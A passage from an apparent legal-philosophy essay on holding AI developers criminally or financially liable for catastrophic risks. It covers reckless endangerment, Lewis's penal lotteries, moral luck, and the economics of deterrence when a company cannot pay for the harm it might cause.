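Jurors might not think that a 1-in-500 chance is a substantial risk. Robinson explains that the law uses a sliding scale, on which the less likely a harm is, the more serious it must be for risking it to be a crime. By that standard, a 1-in-500 chance of a million deaths is surely substantial. But the Code doesn't spell out this scale, and Birch's lawyers could argue that "substantial" means "fairly likely". They would have an even better argument against a charge of reckless endangerment, because that offense refers to danger to "another person" and any one person's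 risk of death was only about 1 in 4 million. Risking a catastrophe is the more suitable charge because it concerns danger to the public as a whole.

Prosecutors would also have to show that the danger was real. Birch's worm crashed on the first outside machine it reached, so Birch's lawyers would compare it to Flaherty's match on the marble floor. In this example, prosecutors could answer by pointing to what Alder's worm did, but real near misses rarely have such a comparison. Jurors know from experience what happens when a bus runs a red light, but they would need experts to explain how a worm spreads, and those experts would probably disagree about how likely a disaster was.

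Whether a risk is justifiable depends on what people gain from it. Robinson's example is dynamite, which might be acceptable for building a hospital but not for entertaining an explosives club. Testing whether a model can hack is worthwhile, so Birch can argue that its case is somewhat like the hospital. But it would have to show that saving two months justified the extra danger.

A prosecution for building frontier AI at all would be much harder to win on this point. The company would cite the medicines and scientific discoveries it expects, and the jury would have to weigh them against a small and disputed chance of mass death. Few judges would want to leave that decision to a jury.

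The defence could also argue that Birch did nothing unusual. A gross deviation from normal conduct is hard to prove if every competitor runs similar tests, and OpenAI has already made a related point in response to California's lawsuit. Joshua Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that English negligence law protects professionals who follow their profession's accepted practice, but only if that practice withstands logical scrutiny. A criminal court could apply the same test and reject the defence even if everyone in the industry uses leaky enclosures.

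The last element is conscious disregard. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for AI developers, reviews several prosecutions that turned on what the defendants knew:

- Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect and preferred to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.
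- In Arizona, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead.
- A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had received repeated warnings, and there had been about 30 earlier incidents. The state's supreme court later held that the murder charge required her to have known that she was endangering someone's life.

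Just Security concludes that a general awareness of AI's dangers is unlikely to make a developer criminally liable. Prosecutors would need facts closer to Knoller's case, such as a company refusing to adopt feasible safeguards after repeated, credible warnings of a specific, imminent harm. All three cases also followed a death, so a company that has hurt nobody may be harder to convict than they suggest.

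Birch's managers had one specific warning about the enclosure they used. That is better evidence than a vague worry about AI, but much weaker than a forecast that a pier will fall between eight and nine o'clock. The prosecution would also have to prove that somebody who knew about the leak approved the test. American law makes this somewhat easier, because under *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909) a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and partly for its benefit. According to Krook, English courts usually look for guilt in a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". In England, Birch might therefore escape conviction if the warning never got past middle management.

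A prosecutor with good documents might get Birch's case to a jury in Pennsylvania, although it would be hard to prove that the worm could have caused widespread damage. A charge against a company for developing frontier AI in general would probably fail on almost every element except the dangerous means.

A developer would be even harder to convict if a customer had released the worm, because prosecutors charging it as an accomplice would have to prove that it intended to help with the crime. Just Security contrasts Backpage, a website whose managers edited prostitution adverts to evade detection, with FedEx, which kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. Several Backpage managers went to prison or pleaded guilty, while the Justice Department dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial. An endangerment charge could avoid the need to prove that intent,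 since it would concern the developer's own recklessness in supplying a dangerous model. But a senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", so federal prosecutors may not be eager to bring such a charge.

### The awareness paradox

Suppose the head of Birch has often warned that AI could kill everyone, while the head of a rival company sincerely thinks such fears are science fiction. Both run the same test in the same kind of enclosure. Prosecutors could use the Birch head's warnings as evidence of conscious disregard. The rival may not be reckless, because he can't consciously disregard a risk he doesn't believe in. The law therefore treats the worried developer more harshly than the complacent one, although the public might prefer to have the worried one in charge.

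Krook argues that several AI chief executives, by predicting that AI may end the world, have admitted that its harms outweigh any benefits. This goes too far, because someone can believe that a disaster is possible and still think the risk worth taking, as Aaronson does with his 2%. Believing that AI may end the world also isn't the same as knowing that a particular enclosure leaks.

Conscious disregard also requires acting despite a known risk, so a company that sees a danger and delays release is not disregarding it. If employees warn that a particular model is unsafe and their company releases it anyway, their messages would help the prosecution.

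That removes some of the unfairness to worried developers, because they can protect themselves by acting on their worries, but it does nothing about complacent ones. Wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid learning the facts, so it might apply to a manager who told engineers to stop writing reports about the enclosure, but not to someone who is honestly overconfident. Companies may also respond by recording fewer concerns. Just Security warns that suppressing internal warnings could itself expose a developer to prosecution, but if concerns are never written down, there is little to suppress and little for investigators to find.

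Robinson's proposed reform would solve part of the problem. Courts would first ask whether the defendant created a risk that the law forbids, judged by what a reasonable person would accept, and then whether the defendant was culpable. He argues that the Code now makes a person's attitude to a risk the core of the offence, so someone can be liable even when the risk was acceptable. Under his rule, a frightened developer who ran a safe test would not be guilty of endangerment, whatever she had said in interviews. An overconfident developer who ran a dangerous test would still escape a charge that required recklessness, unless the legislature extended the offence to negligence.

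### Proposals for new crimes

Krook goes further and proposes strict liability offences, which require no proof of fault, for developers whose AI agents create systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to societies, economies or infrastructures. He models them on British law on chemical leaks into air or water, under which prosecutors don't have to prove intent or carelessness. Duff allows for liability without fault in principle, since a person can endanger others without realising it, but he adds that if liability should depend on fault, recklessness is the natural standard.

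Strict liability would remove the awareness paradox, because liability would not depend on whether a developer was fearful or confident. But it would be hard to decide what triggers the offence. Krook suggests that developers should answer for agents that escape their control or safeguards, but he admits that users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, despite more than twenty years of research. If developers were liable every time this happened, even the most careful would be guilty of a crime. The offence would be fairer if it covered only conduct that a company can avoid, such as testing a worm on a machine with an internet connection, and carried a fine rather than a prison sentence.

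Krook also wants to make it easier to find a company at fault when no single employee is. Australian judges have accepted that a corporation's systems and policies can reveal its state of mind, which is called systems intentionality. Under this approach, an AI developer with poor testing and a weak safety culture could count as reckless even if each manager knew only a few of the relevant facts. This would suit Birch, where dozens of people worked on the test and some sincerely thought it would be safe. Companies would also gain less from ignorance, since having no process for finding dangers would count against them. Krook acknowledges that both civil and criminal law would have to change.

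In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime of "postericide", which she defines as intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is fit to bring about near human extinction. As with the offence of risking a catastrophe, the crime is complete before any disaster occurs. This is necessary because no one could hold a trial afterward. An international offence would also make it harder for companies to avoid liability by moving to a country with weaker laws.

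Postericide wouldn't cover Birch, whose single test was neither systematic nor likely to threaten humanity's survival. It better fits the leaders of a company or government that pursued a dangerous technology for years. But a charge of reckless postericide would again raise the awareness paradox, in its most acute form, because the executives who talk most openly about extinction would be the easiest to accuse. Judges would also have to decide whether the conduct was fit to cause near-extinction, when experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to well above 10%.

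### Vagueness and fair warning

People should be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before they act. Robinson thinks the Model Penal Code fails them here because it never defines which risks are forbidden. Its offences refer to a "risk", a "substantial risk" or a "danger". Acquittals don't clarify which risks are allowed, since the jury may have thought the risk was acceptable or only that this defendant wasn't culpable enough. An AI company planning a new kind of test therefore can't look up how leaky the law allows its test enclosure to be.

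Pennsylvania's supreme court answered a similar complaint in *Commonwealth v. Hughes* (1976), which Flaherty discusses in his *Scatena* dissent. A factory employee spilled half a gallon of flammable solvent, lit a cigarette and threw the match on the floor, starting a fire that killed two people. The court accepted that the statute on risking a catastrophe doesn't list the circumstances that make a risk unreasonable, but thought it didn't need to. The employee had heard repeated warnings about matches, and the consequences of ignoring them were obvious.

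It is less clear that this answer works for AI. The Code's official commentary describes the offence as modelled on European laws against creating a "common danger", and takes fire as the typical case because ordinary people know how destructive it can be. Ordinary people don't know AI agents in the same way. The best reply is that AI developers know more about them than ordinary people do. If Birch's own engineers called the enclosure leaky, Birch had a clearer warning than any statute could have given it. A developer who took every known precaution and met a danger that nobody had thought of would have had no such warning, but wouldn't be reckless either.

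Robinson would have a statute name the factors that matter, including the probability, the possible harm and the circumstances, rather than describe every forbidden risk. It would exempt risks that people commonly take and the community generally thinks lawful. Drivers and factory owners could rely on that exemption, but frontier developers would have trouble doing so because only a handful of companies do what they do.

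Even with a better definition, jurors might judge Alder and Birch by different standards. Robinson cites evidence that people greatly overestimate a risk once the harm has happened, so a jury that would convict Alder could easily acquit Birch, who took the same risk. A legislature could reduce this problem, and give companies fair warning, by making it a crime to test self-copying software outside an approved enclosure. Jurors would then only have to decide where the test took place. But such a law would cover only the dangers legislators had anticipated, and the next reckless test might involve a different one.

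## Punishments that consist in a risk

A jury that convicted Alder and acquitted Birch would be letting luck decide who is punished, but much of the criminal law also makes punishment depend on luck. Kadish (1994), in *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw*, describes a man who stabbed his son, pleaded guilty and got parole after several months in jail. Three months later the son died, having been in hospital since the attack, and prosecutors charged the father with murder, though he had done nothing new. If a better surgeon had saved the son, the father would have faced no further punishment.

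In Lewis's example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, and only Dee hits his target. Lewis makes the strange suggestion that the law already sentences both men to the same lottery over punishment, which Dee loses.

### The explanations Lewis rejects

Dee and Dum had the same wicked desires and exposed their victims to the same danger, so they seem to deserve the same punishment. Both have shown that they are dangerous. If the point of punishment is to condemn such conduct, either man can serve as the example. Punishing hits more harshly than misses doesn't seem to improve deterrence either, because a gunman doesn't separately choose whether to hit.

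Some defences of the difference appeal only to prudence. A public that has seen an innocent person killed may demand revenge, and a sudden reform might suggest that the state no longer takes murder seriously. Lewis accepts that these could be good reasons for leaving the law alone. But they don't show that the difference is just, because a punishment can be unjust even if the public demands it.

Other defences concern incentives. One is that if Dum faces the penalty for murder even when he misses, he may as well reload and try again. Lewis replies that the law could punish two shots more than one, whether or not either hits. Another is that punishment only has to ensure that criminals don't gain from their crimes, and Dum gained nothing from his. Lewis thinks such punishment would deter only the most calculating criminals, and that the argument ignores the other purposes of punishment, such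 as protecting people from Dum.

A better argument for punishing successful attempts more severely is that success is evidence of a wholehearted attempt, which deserves more punishment than a halfhearted one. Someone who plans carefully and takes aim is more likely to hit than someone who fires vaguely in his enemy's direction. Lewis agrees with this but thinks a hit is very poor evidence of wholeheartedness. It would be unjust to punish criminals according to their age, even if old criminals were on average more wholehearted than young ones and age were a better guide than success.

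### Moral luck

Perhaps Dee does deserve more punishment, through bad luck alone. Philosophers call this moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* uses Thomas Nagel's definition, under which moral luck occurs when a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and we judge him for it anyway.

Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's view that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck stops it from achieving anything. Kant would presumably have said the same about a bad will, so on his view Dum is as guilty as Dee. Most people don't react that way. As Kadish recounts, Adam Smith observed that we resent a failed attempt less than a successful one, and called this an "irregularity" in human feelings.

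Kadish thinks we can accept some kinds of moral luck. A person may be lucky never to have had a reason to betray a friend, but someone who does betray a friend has still made a choice, and we blame her for that choice. Luck that comes after the choice is harder to accept, because it doesn't change what she chose. Lewis draws much the same distinction, and complains that calling Dee's misfortune "moral luck" mostly just names the puzzle.

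The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has a neater answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. He argues that a successful killer is responsible for more than a failed one but is no more blameworthy. By this reasoning, Alder is responsible for thousands of deaths and Birch for none, though they are equally to blame. That could explain why only Alder owes compensation, but not why Alder should get the heavier punishment.

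### From drawing straws to the victim's fate

Lewis distinguishes several kinds of penal lottery. In a pure lottery the winners suffer nothing, while in an impure one everybody suffers something but the losers suffer more. A lottery is overt if the court announces the punishment as a risk, and covert if the court announces something else, such as prison, that everyone knows is risky.

His historical example is decimation. When a regiment mutinied, one soldier in ten was executed, so each mutineer's punishment was a 10% risk of execution. This was an overt lottery and nearly a pure one, except that every soldier also suffered the terror of waiting.

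Lewis then imagines a lottery for attempted murder and changes it one step at a time:

1. The court works out how much risk the criminal imposed and makes him run the same risk. If his victim had an 80% chance of dying, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones. If he made a halfhearted attempt with a 40% chance, he draws from four short and six long. A short straw means death.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the results secret unless the court convicts.
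3. The official announces the results at once, so people may know during the trial that the defendant will survive even if he is guilty.
4. Winners now get a short prison sentence, so that people will still take the trial seriously.
5. Instead of drawing straws, the official re-enacts the crime with a stand-in for the victim. If the stand-in dies, the criminal loses.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the criminal dies. If the victim lived, the criminal gets the short sentence.

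The last version, which Lewis calls a lottery by enactment, is how the law in his example already treats Dee and Dum. He argues that none of the steps from drawing straws to this version makes a significant difference to justice, so the present law is just if and only if drawing straws is. The changes only save trouble, since nobody has to volunteer to stand in front of a gun.

Lotteries by enactment also spare the court from defining "amount of risk". Lewis lists four possible meanings: the objective chance of death, how likely death would seem to an observer with the best feasible measurements, how likely it should have seemed to someone who knew only what the criminal knew, and how likely the criminal actually thought it was, however foolishly. For Birch these could differ widely. If a bug in the worm's code guaranteed that it would crash, the objective chance of disaster was zero, while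 a sensible person with the engineers' information might have said 1 in 500 and an overconfident manager one in a million. A court drawing straws has to pick one of these numbers, but in a lottery by enactment the same event settles both the victim's fate and the criminal's, so their risks match in all four senses.

That is clever, but a match isn't always what we want. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a would-be killer whose bullets the FBI has secretly replaced with blanks. Like the housemate with the dud bullet, he is as guilty as if the danger had been real. But a lottery by enactment always gives him the winner's penalty, even if, given what he knew, his victim had a 70% chance of dying. Similarly, if Birch's worm was bound to crash, Birch could never have lost its lottery.

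Probably no one thinks of the law as a lottery, either. Lewis points out in a footnote that if the victim's chance of death were exactly 50%, the court could reverse the rule and execute the criminal when the victim lives. The criminal's risk of execution would be the same, but hardly anyone would accept the reversed rule. Legislators presumably punish murder more severely than attempted murder because they think murder is worse. Course material on MIT OpenCourseWare raises the question of whether a rationale can make a law just if the people who made the law don't hold it.

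### Equal chances and unequal fates

Even if the law is a lottery, it may not be a fair one. Lewis presents the dispute as a dialogue between "Yes", who thinks that a penal lottery treats equally guilty people equally, and "No", who disagrees. Yes says that the guilty all face the same odds. No points out that some end up dead and others go free. Yes attributes that difference to luck, and No answers that the court chose to leave their punishment to luck.

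Yes then argues that the state exposes soldiers and astronauts to unequal luck without treating them unfairly. No objects that astronauts volunteer, and Yes replies that criminals do too if they know the penalty when they commit the crime. No then says that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally. Yes answers that courts don't try to equalise suffering. They don't give a cheerful man a longer sentence because he minds prison less, and if one prisoner gets lung cancer, they don't make the others suffer to match. No calls this "grim sophistry", and Yes ends by noting that we happily use lotteries to share out things that we can't divide.

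On whether the present law is just, Lewis thinks that the Yes side is winning the argument but that the No side is somehow right. He concludes: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

Kadish objects that a lottery "detaches punishment from desert", because two people who deserve the same punishment get different ones for reasons unrelated to them. A child who gets two spankings while his sister gets one for the same offence feels wronged, and telling him that his parents left it to chance won't help. The philosopher Michael Davis disagrees. He argues that it is unjust to give someone more than he deserves, but not to let someone else off lightly, so the loser is merely envious. Davis may be right that Alder can't complain about a penalty it deserved, but the people Birch endangered might complain that Birch got off lightly.

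In another published reply, *Moral Luck and Liability Lotteries*, Sela (2010) argues that the theory undermines itself. If the harm Dee did is only the losing draw in a lottery, it can't also be a reason for holding him liable. The bullet's path also may not be the only thing beyond his control, so a lottery based on that alone wouldn't accurately measure his guilt.

The weakest part of Yes's case is the comparison of punishment to things we can't divide. Spiekermann's *Good Reasons for Losers* considers two people who need the same kidney. A lottery is a fair way to choose between them because there is only one kidney and nobody can usefully have half of it. But punishment, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes, is neither scarce nor indivisible. A court can send two equally guilty men to prison for ten years each instead of executing one and freeing the other.

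Spiekermann adds that the losers of a lottery deserve a reason to accept the result, and that equal odds aren't reason enough. It should also be true that they could easily have won, as it is when the allocator tosses a coin. Suppose instead that he decides by looking up the numbers both patients drew in a university admissions lottery 25 years ago. Neither patient remembers the numbers, so beforehand each seems to have an even chance. But with a different number the loser would have gone to a different university, made different friends and become a rather different person, so it's hardly true that she, as she is now, could easily have won.

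Dee does fairly well by this test, because a slight twitch of his hand would have made him miss. AI companies may do worse. For example, if the code in Alder's worm made its spread inevitable, Alder could not easily have won, whatever its engineers believed about the odds.

### Harcourt's case for chance

Duff responded to penal lotteries in a 1990 article, where he argued that a lottery is generally fair only when there is no other practicable or morally acceptable way to share out a benefit or burden. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt quotes him with approval in *Randomization in Criminal Justice* (Harcourt, Harel and colleagues, 2009), but thinks that criminal sentencing meets this condition. A legislator may be sure that murder is worse than picking pockets, yet have no principle or evidence for deciding whether an aggravated assault deserves six months in prison or twelve. Harcourt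 says that anyone who picks a number then is taking a leap of faith. He would rather draw it at random, within a range that reflects how serious the crime is, but he wouldn't draw lots to decide whom to accuse.

Four other scholars reply to Harcourt in the same exchange. Alon Harel says that choosing randomisation over the alternatives itself needs a moral principle or evidence of the kind Harcourt distrusts. Ken Levy argues that people have a right not to be punished, so the state must always try to justify punishing them. Michael O'Hear concedes that luck already plays a huge part in who gets caught and which judge they face. But he argues that a random draw would make it pointless to hold public sentencing hearings and require judges to give reasons that a higher court can review. He would prefer judges simply to admit when a decision is close.

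Alice Ristroph asks why a court shouldn't impose six months if reason supports any sentence between six and twelve months. Harcourt calls this the most difficult challenge, and his only answer is that he isn't yet strong enough to let people go unpunished. Her point seems decisive against his lottery, since uncertainty about whether someone deserves extra months in prison is a reason not to impose them. Harcourt's argument wouldn't support Lewis's lottery anyway, because drawing a sentence from a narrow range is very different from drawing between freedom and death.

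### When nobody is left to collect

Lewis didn't discuss AI or human extinction, but we can infer from his cases that the outcome of a crime can decide the punishment only if a court survives that outcome. A court can punish Dee after he kills one man, but if an AI system killed everyone, there would be no court and nobody to punish.

Suppose a third company, Cedar, trains a model that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the model turns out to be harmless. Cedar has won its lottery and pays a modest fine for taking the risk. If it had lost, the penalty would have been dissolution, meaning that the company ceases to exist. With a court present in both cases, Cedar's expected penalty would have been

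(0.99 × fine) + (0.01 × dissolution).

But nobody would have been there to dissolve Cedar, so the second term disappears and Cedar no longer risks the harsher punishment. Only the fine remains, which corresponds to the short prison sentence that Lewis added so that people would take the trial seriously.

Extinction wouldn't be a punishment, because it would fall equally on the guilty and the innocent. Lewis says that a defendant's fear while he waits for a verdict can't count as penal for the same reason. This answers the reply that Cedar's executives ran a 1% risk of the most severe penalty there is, since they would have died too.

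An overt lottery would solve the problem, because a court could hold the draw even though nothing had gone wrong. If the court found that Cedar had imposed a 1% risk, it would draw one of 100 tickets, and one of them would dissolve the company or cancel any licence it legally needed to train frontier models. (Strictly, the court could hold the draw only in the 99% of cases in which people survive, so it would need 99 tickets to make Cedar's overall chance of losing exactly 1%.) These penalties would not physically harm anyone, but Lewis says his argument works almost as well with a maximum penalty other than death. A company that kept taking such risks would also probably draw the losing ticket eventually. If Cedar took the same risk 69 times and humanity survived, it would have about a 50% chance of having drawn that ticket at least once.

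This repair gives up the main advantage of a lottery by enactment, because the court now has to estimate the risk. Chance is also unnecessary. An overt lottery works where the present law fails by penalising Cedar for the risk without waiting for the harm, and an ordinary fine can do that too. If Cedar is worth $500 billion, a 1% chance of dissolution costs its owners $5 billion on average, so the court could fine it that amount instead. Two equally reckless companies of the same size would pay the same fine, and neither would be in the position of Kadish's spanked child. A court can't dissolve 1% of a company, but it can suspend a licence for a few months. By Duff's test, the lottery is hard to justify when these alternatives are available. Whether it would deter companies better than a fine is a separate question.

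### Whether one company's risk can answer a risk to billions

Lewis's lottery is appealing partly because the punishment resembles the crime. The resemblance is much weaker in Cedar's case. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance of losing one company is trivial by comparison.

Cedar could answer that its 1% risk matches the risk each person faced, but a company that endangered a single neighbour to the same degree would then get the same odds. The court could add losing tickets as the number of people at risk goes up, as Lewis adds short straws for a more dangerous attempt. But it would run out of winning tickets long before the punishment was proportionate, and Cedar would be certain to lose. So if proportionality matters, the argument supports taking away Cedar's licence outright, or at least a much heavier penalty than a 1% draw.

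Dissolution is also a blunt punishment. Most of the people who lost their jobs would have had no part in the decision, and Cedar could protect itself by running each dangerous project through a small subsidiary whose dissolution would do it little harm.

Cedar's gamble was itself a lottery, and Cedar entered everyone else in it without asking. Spiekermann thinks that people who lose such a gamble also deserve a reason to accept the result. He discusses a vaccine that will kill 1,000 children because of their genes, although nobody can tell beforehand which children. These children seem to face the same risk as everyone else, but they are certain to die if vaccinated. AI may be similar. If training had already given a model a lethal goal and the ability to pursue it, the 1% described only what people knew, and the public may never have had a real chance of surviving. Deciding Cedar's punishment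 by drawing a ticket from a drum at least gives Cedar a real chance.

### Whether courts would allow it

American judges react badly to colleagues who leave decisions to chance. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, describes a New York judge who tossed a coin to decide whether a defendant should serve 20 or 30 days in jail. The state's misconduct commission barred him from office, saying that "a court of law is not a game of chance". In Michigan, Judge Helen Brown was censured for tossing a coin to decide which relatives would have two children on Christmas Eve, after she found both sides' arguments equally good. Her decision seems sensible, since only one side could have the children that evening and neither had a better claim. If judges may not use chance even in such a case, they are unlikely to welcome it when a company's survival is at stake.

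Such punishments also face constitutional objections. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, and justices in the majority compared it to a lottery and to being struck by lightning. The legal scholar Dan Markel wanted to extend this sort of reasoning to ordinary sentencing. According to Hessick (2026), in *Equality and Justice*, Markel distinguished discriminatory decisions, such as those based on race, from arbitrary ones, based on something like a defendant's name, and from random ones, based on a coin or a roulette wheel. He thought all three conflicted with equal treatment, which requires similar punishments for similar offenders who commit similar crimes. He drew on the Supreme Court's death penalty and punitive damages cases, the rule against vague laws, and the guarantee of equal protection.

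If Cedar and an equally reckless competitor each drew a ticket and only Cedar lost, Markel would presumably say that the state had treated them unequally. A defender of the lottery could reply, as Yes does, that the punishment was the risk, which both companies faced. But the justices in *Furman* looked at who was actually sentenced to death, so a court that followed their approach would probably look at which company was dissolved.

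Hessick objects that Markel's pursuit of equality can lead to injustice, because fixed rules leave out facts that matter in a particular case. This is a good argument for giving judges discretion, but it does little to support the lottery. A court could set Cedar's odds after examining everything the company did, but the result of the draw itself would not depend on any of those facts.

The law does sometimes allow officials to decide by chance, however. Samaha could find almost no case in which a court had struck down an official decision because it was deliberately random. Judges accepted the draft lottery for the Vietnam War, and most courts assign cases to judges by lot. He also suggests that a court might not violate established doctrine if it identified the murderers who most deserved to die and then spared half of them at random. So Congress might be able to create a licence lottery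 with published odds, especially if every company in it already deserved to lose its licence and the draw only spared some of them. A judge who held such a lottery without a statute authorising it would probably face discipline.

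## Why penalties after the harm fail to deter catastrophe

Even if Congress authorised a licence lottery, it would be worth holding only if it made AI companies more careful. The same is true of fines and damages. According to a fairly simple economic theory of deterrence, the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent, even if the courts survive to hear the case.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking the law as an economic choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose an offence brings in an income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing an amount of money f. The offender's expected utility is then

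p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value that the offender puts on a given amount of money. For someone who cares only about average gains, this comes down to Y − pf. The last term, the probability of the penalty times its size, is the expected sanction. By this reckoning, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters exactly as well as a certain fine of $100.

Catching people is expensive, so if offenders respond only to the expected sanction, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few severely. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries punished criminals so harshly in the 18th and 19th centuries, when most offenders got away. But the policy works only if the government can make the penalty large enough.

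### What a company can lose

Imagine a company called Dogwood that is worth $500 billion and wants to deploy a system with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion.

But Dogwood can't lose more than it is worth, so it faces an expected loss of only

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion.

Dogwood's engineers propose a safeguard that costs $4 billion and halves the risk. It would reduce expected harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, a $10 billion benefit to society that exceeds the cost. But Dogwood's own expected loss would fall only from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Dogwood would spend $4 billion to save $2.5 billion, so it will skip the safeguard if it cares only about money.

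*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) covers the general case. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat one of $30,000. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if it happens. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. But an injurer whose wealth y is less than L, and who cares only about his expected cost, minimises x + p(x)y instead. The poorer he is, the less care he takes, and if he is poor enough he takes none.

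Shavell adds that such people also engage in dangerous activities too often. His example is an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars in damage, because the company has only $100 million to lose. Similarly, if Dogwood's system were worth $8 billion in total, all of it profit to Dogwood, the company would deploy it because it expects to lose only $5 billion, even though the expected harm is $20 billion.

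These sums are based on strict liability. Shavell points out that the negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care escapes liability. If a court would count the safeguard as reasonable care, Dogwood would buy it, since spending $4 billion would avoid the whole $5 billion. But this works only for fairly cheap precautions. Dogwood would skip a safeguard costing $6 billion under either rule, even though it would still be worth the money to society. The negligence rule also does little to stop a company from deploying a system that is too dangerous even with every reasonable precaution, because the company pays nothing for the risk that remains.

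One possible solution is to increase the damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should then equal the harm divided by the chance that a court will hold the injurer liable. For example, if a company does $1 billion of harm and its victims have only a one-in-four chance of proving it, the award should be $4 billion, which brings the expected sanction back to $1 billion. *Deterrence and Damages* replies that courts almost never need to multiply damages, because other remedies, often much smaller, can deter just as well. Under the negligence rule, for instance, a company can avoid liability completely by being careful, so a modest threat may be enough to deter carelessness.

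The multiplier makes up for the chance that a company gets away with a harm, but it can't help when the company is too poor to pay for the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize economists for treating these two problems as one. If Dogwood's victims had a 50% chance of proving their case, the rule would call for damages of $4 trillion. Dogwood would still have only $500 billion, so its expected loss would be $2.5 billion, and a larger award would not raise it.

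Even for ordinary accidents, the evidence that punitive damages deter is weak. The economist W. Kip Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. That may be partly because many companies sell in both kinds of state and can't easily make a safer product for just one.

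Dogwood also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Fairly priced cover for the full $2 trillion would cost $20 billion, and three quarters of that would pay for losses that Dogwood could otherwise leave to its victims. A law could instead require companies to own enough to pay for the worst harm they might do. Shavell objects that this would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. Dogwood would have to give up its project even if it were willing to pay the full $20 billion.

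Prison can threaten people who have no more money to lose, and Shavell suggests it for that reason, though it is expensive for society. Prison also addresses Polinsky and Shavell's worry that damages against a corporation often hurt its shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. Pommey (2026) shows that when people inside a firm can't pay their penalties in full, how a regulator divides the penalties among them affects how careful they are. But if prosecutors have to wait for the harm, Dogwood's managers still face prison in only one case out of a hundred.

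### Charging for the risk itself

A charge on the risk would change Dogwood's decision. Suppose a regulator charges each company for the expected harm of what it does, whether or not anything goes wrong. (Compulsory insurance is one way to collect such a charge.) Dogwood would pay $20 billion without the safeguard. With it, Dogwood would pay a $10 billion charge plus $4 billion for the safeguard, so it would save $6 billion. The charge works because Dogwood can afford $20 billion but could never pay $2 trillion.

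A penal lottery with the same odds as the catastrophe would not work. Like Cedar's 1% draw, it would cost the owners $5 billion on average, as the lawsuit does. If the safeguard also halved the odds of the draw, buying it would again save Dogwood only $2.5 billion. The table gives Dogwood's expected cost under each arrangement, including the price of the safeguard.

| Arrangement | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Dogwood's choice |
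|---|---|---|---|
| Damages after the harm (strict liability) | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | Skips it |
| Charge equal to the expected harm | $20 billion | $14 billion | Buys it |
| Lottery with the same odds as the catastrophe | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | Skips it |
| Lottery with four times those odds | $20 billion | $14 billion | Buys it |

The matching lottery fails because Dogwood is worth only a quarter of the harm it might do, not because the penalty depends on chance. A court would have to multiply the lottery's odds by four to make up for that. A guaranteed fine of $5 billion, like the one that could replace Cedar's draw, would be too small for the same reason.

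A lottery has too few winning tickets when the harm is large enough, as in Cedar's case, and a charge has a similar limit. If Dogwood's system had a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion in harm, the charge would take the entire company. For Cedar's 80 million expected deaths, the charge would be $800 billion even at $10,000 per life, which is far too low. A charge that no company can pay is effectively a ban, and for risks of that size an explicit ban may be more honest.

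### Developers who would die too, and developers who see no danger

If the catastrophe would kill Dogwood's chief executive along with everyone else, the threat of a later penalty gives him no further reason to prevent it. He already has reason to fear death more than any fine, but that fear only makes him weigh the risk to himself against the rewards to himself. He might accept a 1% chance of dying in return for a good chance of enormous wealth and a place in history, and some mountaineers accept similar odds for much less. His decision also endangers eight billion people, and a penalty he has to face while everybody is still alive can make him take account of their lives as well as his own.

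An overconfident company, the kind that worried van der Merwe and colleagues, is even harder to deter. If Dogwood's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, they will treat the threat of losing $500 billion as an expected loss of $5 million, and they won't spend $4 billion to halve the risk. Making Dogwood rich enough to pay for all the harm would hardly help, because a 1-in-100,000 chance of owing $2 trillion is still an expected loss of only $20 million.

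With a charge, the managers' opinion of the danger matters much less. If the regulator decides that the risk is 1%, Dogwood saves money by buying the safeguard, even if everyone at the company thinks that estimate is far too high. A lottery with published odds has the same advantage, because managers who don't believe in the catastrophe can still accept the odds of the draw. But both depend on the regulator's estimate. If the managers were right about the risk, the charge would make them spend $4 billion to prevent $10 million in expected harm.

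### Whether a gamble deters better than a fine

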